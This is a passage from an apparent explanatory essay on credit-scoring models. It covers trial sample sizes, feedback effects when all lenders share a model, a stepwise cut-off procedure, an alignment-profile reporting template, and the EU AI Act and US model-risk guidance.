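At present, 8% of the lender's borrowers default. The lender wants to detect a rise to 10%, and accepts two kinds of error. If the new version makes no difference, the trial should have only a 5% chance of finding one (the 5% level). If defaults really do rise to 10%, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). The number of borrowers needed in each arm is

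n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two default rates. The numbers z₁ and z₂ come from the bell curve and are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. So

n = 2.80² × [0.08 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.90] / 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

Smaller effects need far larger trials. Detecting a rise from 8% to 9% would take about 12,200 borrowers in each arm. The lender can expose fewer people to the new version by putting more on the old one. With one borrower in ten on the new version, detecting a rise from 8% to 10% would take about 1,900 borrowers on the new version and 17,300 on the old one.

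If the new version raises defaults to 10%, about 64 people in an arm of 3,200 will default because of it. The trial also has a one-in-five chance of missing the rise, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the new version is harmless. The lender should report the range of effects that fits the data. If 8.0% of borrowers default under the old version and 8.4% under the new one, the range runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. This range supports the claim in step 1 but doesn't rule out a one-point rise.

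Checking the results early makes false alarms more likely. With four evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13%. The lender could test at the 1.25% level each time, which keeps that chance at or below 5% but makes real harm harder to detect. When the purpose is to protect borrowers, it may be better to accept more false alarms, since a false alarm only delays a new model, while undetected harm leaves people in default.

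### Effects that appear only when everyone is scored

A trial of this kind measures what happens to one person who moves to the new version while most other people's circumstances stay the same. The result can differ greatly from D(θ), which in performative prediction describes the population after the lender has deployed the model to everyone.

For example, more defaults mean more repossessed cars for sale, which lowers the value of every borrower's car and makes it harder for those in trouble to clear their debt by selling. Suppose that each extra 10% of a town's borrowers on the new version raises the whole town's default rate by 0.3 percentage points. When half of the borrowers are on it, both arms of the trial have a default rate of 9.5%, so the trial shows no difference, but the rate rises to 11% at full release.

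A lending model's effects also depend on how many lenders use it. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who would repay. If their errors are unrelated, all three refuse only one in a thousand of those people. If they use the same model, all three refuse the same one in ten. A trial at the first lender would miss this, because the people it refused could still borrow from the other two. Applicants also have little reason to learn how to raise their score while few lenders use the model.

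Assigning whole towns to one version or the other would reveal effects within a town, but it requires more people because borrowers in the same town share an economy, so their outcomes are partly alike. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of borrowers per town and ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a town. With 100 borrowers per town and a ρ of 0.01, each arm needs about 6,400 people in 64 towns. The lender could also vary the share of borrowers on the new version from town to town and check whether the harm grows with it. But no lender can run a trial of a change across the whole country.

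### Loosening the rule a little at a time

A lender can also widen a release gradually and make allowance for the changes it expects to cause. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give a procedure for doing this with a cut-off. The lender chooses a ceiling for its average loss and starts with a cut-off so strict that it loses nothing. In each round it looks for the loosest cut-off for which the following sum stays at or below the ceiling:

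loss estimated from the latest data + margin for sampling error + τ × (change in the cut-off)

The last term guards against shifts in the population that the new cut-off will cause, and τ is how strong the lender assumes those shifts could be. The lender then deploys the new cut-off, collects fresh data and repeats the calculation. It stops when the next step would be smaller than a preset minimum.

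Suppose the loss is the share of applicants who get a loan and default, and the ceiling is 4%. The lender now accepts people with an estimated risk of up to 10% and sets τ at 0.2. For a cut-off of 12%, the loss estimated from the latest data is 3.0%, the sampling margin is 0.6%, and the guard is 0.2 times the increase of 2 percentage points, or 0.4%. The total is exactly 4%, so the lender may raise the cut-off to 12%. For a cut-off of 13%, the figures are 3.2%, 0.6% and 0.6%, and their total of 4.4% exceeds the ceiling.

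Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the lender chooses, the true loss stays under the ceiling in every round. The proof requires τ to exceed the real strength of the feedback, which is usually unknown, so the lender has to rely on its knowledge of the market to set τ. The calculation also needs repayment outcomes for people just beyond the current cut-off, so the lender would have to lend to some of them at random. The ceiling protects borrowers only if the lender includes their losses in the formula.

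### An alignment profile for a credit model

Once a lender has results, it needs to report them without overclaiming. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, the paper that audited sixteen benchmarks, proposes replacing a single alignment score with an *alignment profile* of six entries. The first entry gives the level of the claim: the model (what training produced), the response (outputs for fixed inputs), the interaction (behaviour over a conversation) or the deployment (the system in use, with its rules and supervision). Evidence from one level is enough only for claims at that level.

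The table fills in a profile for the invented lender after its trial.

| Entry | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | deployment: the new version does not raise two-year defaults by two percentage points or more |
| Evidence about the model | logistic regression; average loss on a hold-out sample that contains only people who were given loans |
| Evidence about interaction | not measured: whether applicants can understand an estimate or get a mistake corrected |
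| Scaffold | the price rule, the same for both versions |
| Context | 6,400 car-loan borrowers in one region; staff could not override the price; other lenders used other models |
| Scope | this version with this price rule, for similar borrowers; defaults of 8.4% against 8.0%, a difference between −0.9 and +1.7 points; no claim about borrowers' finances or about use by every lender |

"Not measured" is an acceptable answer, because it shows the reader how far the claim extends. But a company could answer "not measured" throughout and still claim that its product is aligned in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the template can't prevent this, and they rely on readers to notice the contradiction.

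A borrower can also learn very little from a complete profile. If it gives the context as "consumers" and the scope as "typical use", nobody can tell which deployments the evidence covers. An average over all borrowers can hide harm to people with Dev's record. Without a baseline, a default rate doesn't show what the model changed.

The template has no entry for the alignment target, so a lender could fill in every row truthfully with its own profits as the target. It also has no date or version number, although the next retraining may make a profile out of date. Adding the target, the date the lender set it and the version tested would fill both gaps.

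### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides duties according to what each party controls. A *provider* develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name, and a *deployer* uses a system in its work. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

| Party | What it can change | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | the parameters | document training, testing and evaluation; inform companies that build systems on the model |
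| Provider of a high-risk system | the system's design | collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | the staff, the data it supplies, and whether to keep using the system | follow the instructions, supervise, monitor, and suspend use if the system presents a risk |

The duties in the first row are listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a law firm's copy of the text. They took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not suspend them. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on these duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This saves small companies a lot of paperwork, but fine-tuning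 can cause emergent misalignment, which would not appear in the original provider's test results.

Credit scoring of individuals is in the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives consumer credit and mortgages as examples, and excludes systems that only monitor loans a bank has already made. The second row of the table comes from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that this monitoring should, where relevant, cover a system's interactions with other AI systems, which testing one model alone would miss. The third row comes from the European Commission's *Article 26*, under which deployers must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Banks can meet the basic monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

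The high-risk rules do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027.

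Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption is poorly suited to feedback loops. A lender's scoring system can keep the same design for years while its decisions change the people it scores, and that change would not end the exemption.

### US guidance on model risk

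For fifteen years, US banks followed a 2011 supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the country's three main bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

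The new guidance comes close to the relational view of alignment. The regulators write that similar models at two banks may pose different risks, and that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused". By their definition, a fixed pricing formula like the invented lender's would probably not count as a model, but harm from decisions based on a model's output does count as model risk. They advise banks to define a model's purpose before building it, to have independent experts challenge it, and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. They also say that a bank that buys a model should still test and monitor it, even if the seller keeps the code secret, and that banks should consider the combined risk when several models share data or methods.

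These checks are mainly designed to protect the bank. The regulators list the consequences as financial losses, errors in accounts and poor management decisions. Comparing outputs with outcomes would also miss a self-fulfilling price, like the 24% rate that made an estimate of 36% come true.

The guidance is also weaker than the EU's rules. It is mostly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. In April the OCC said the regulators planned to ask for public comments on how banks use them.

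### Whether anyone remains answerable

If harm comes from a whole system, each party can blame another. Suppose a borrower loses a car because the loan's interest rate was high. The developer can point out that its model's risk estimates were accurate, the lender that it priced the risk it was given, the credit bureau that it reported true facts, and all three that the borrower signed the contract. The borrower may then find that everyone did their job and nobody owes an explanation. Calling the model misaligned at least lets the borrower hold the developer responsible.

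But responsibility can be clear even when a harm has several causes. A builder and an electrician can each be fully answerable for their own part in a fire. The law can give each party duties that match what it can change, and one person can also be answerable for the whole result. The AI teams that wrote the sepsis program did better when they had a safety lead and written safety requirements. US regulators similarly advise banks to specify who is responsible at each stage of a model's life. Blaming only the developer would often leave the decision to someone who can't fix the problem, as with the invented lender, whose price rule caused the borrowers' losses.

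The reply is sound in principle, but current rules only partly reflect it. In one of the Commission's examples, a credit agency runs a scoring system and passes the scores to a lender. The agency is the deployer, so the duties to supervise and monitor seem to fall on it, while the lender decides who gets a loan. No single lender can control harm that arises because many lenders use the same model, and only a regulator or a legislature could deal with it.

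The duties described here also do not clearly make anyone answerable when the estimate is accurate and the price is lawful but borrowers end up worse off. A lender could voluntarily make one person responsible for the target for borrowers' finances, with authority over both the model and the price rule.
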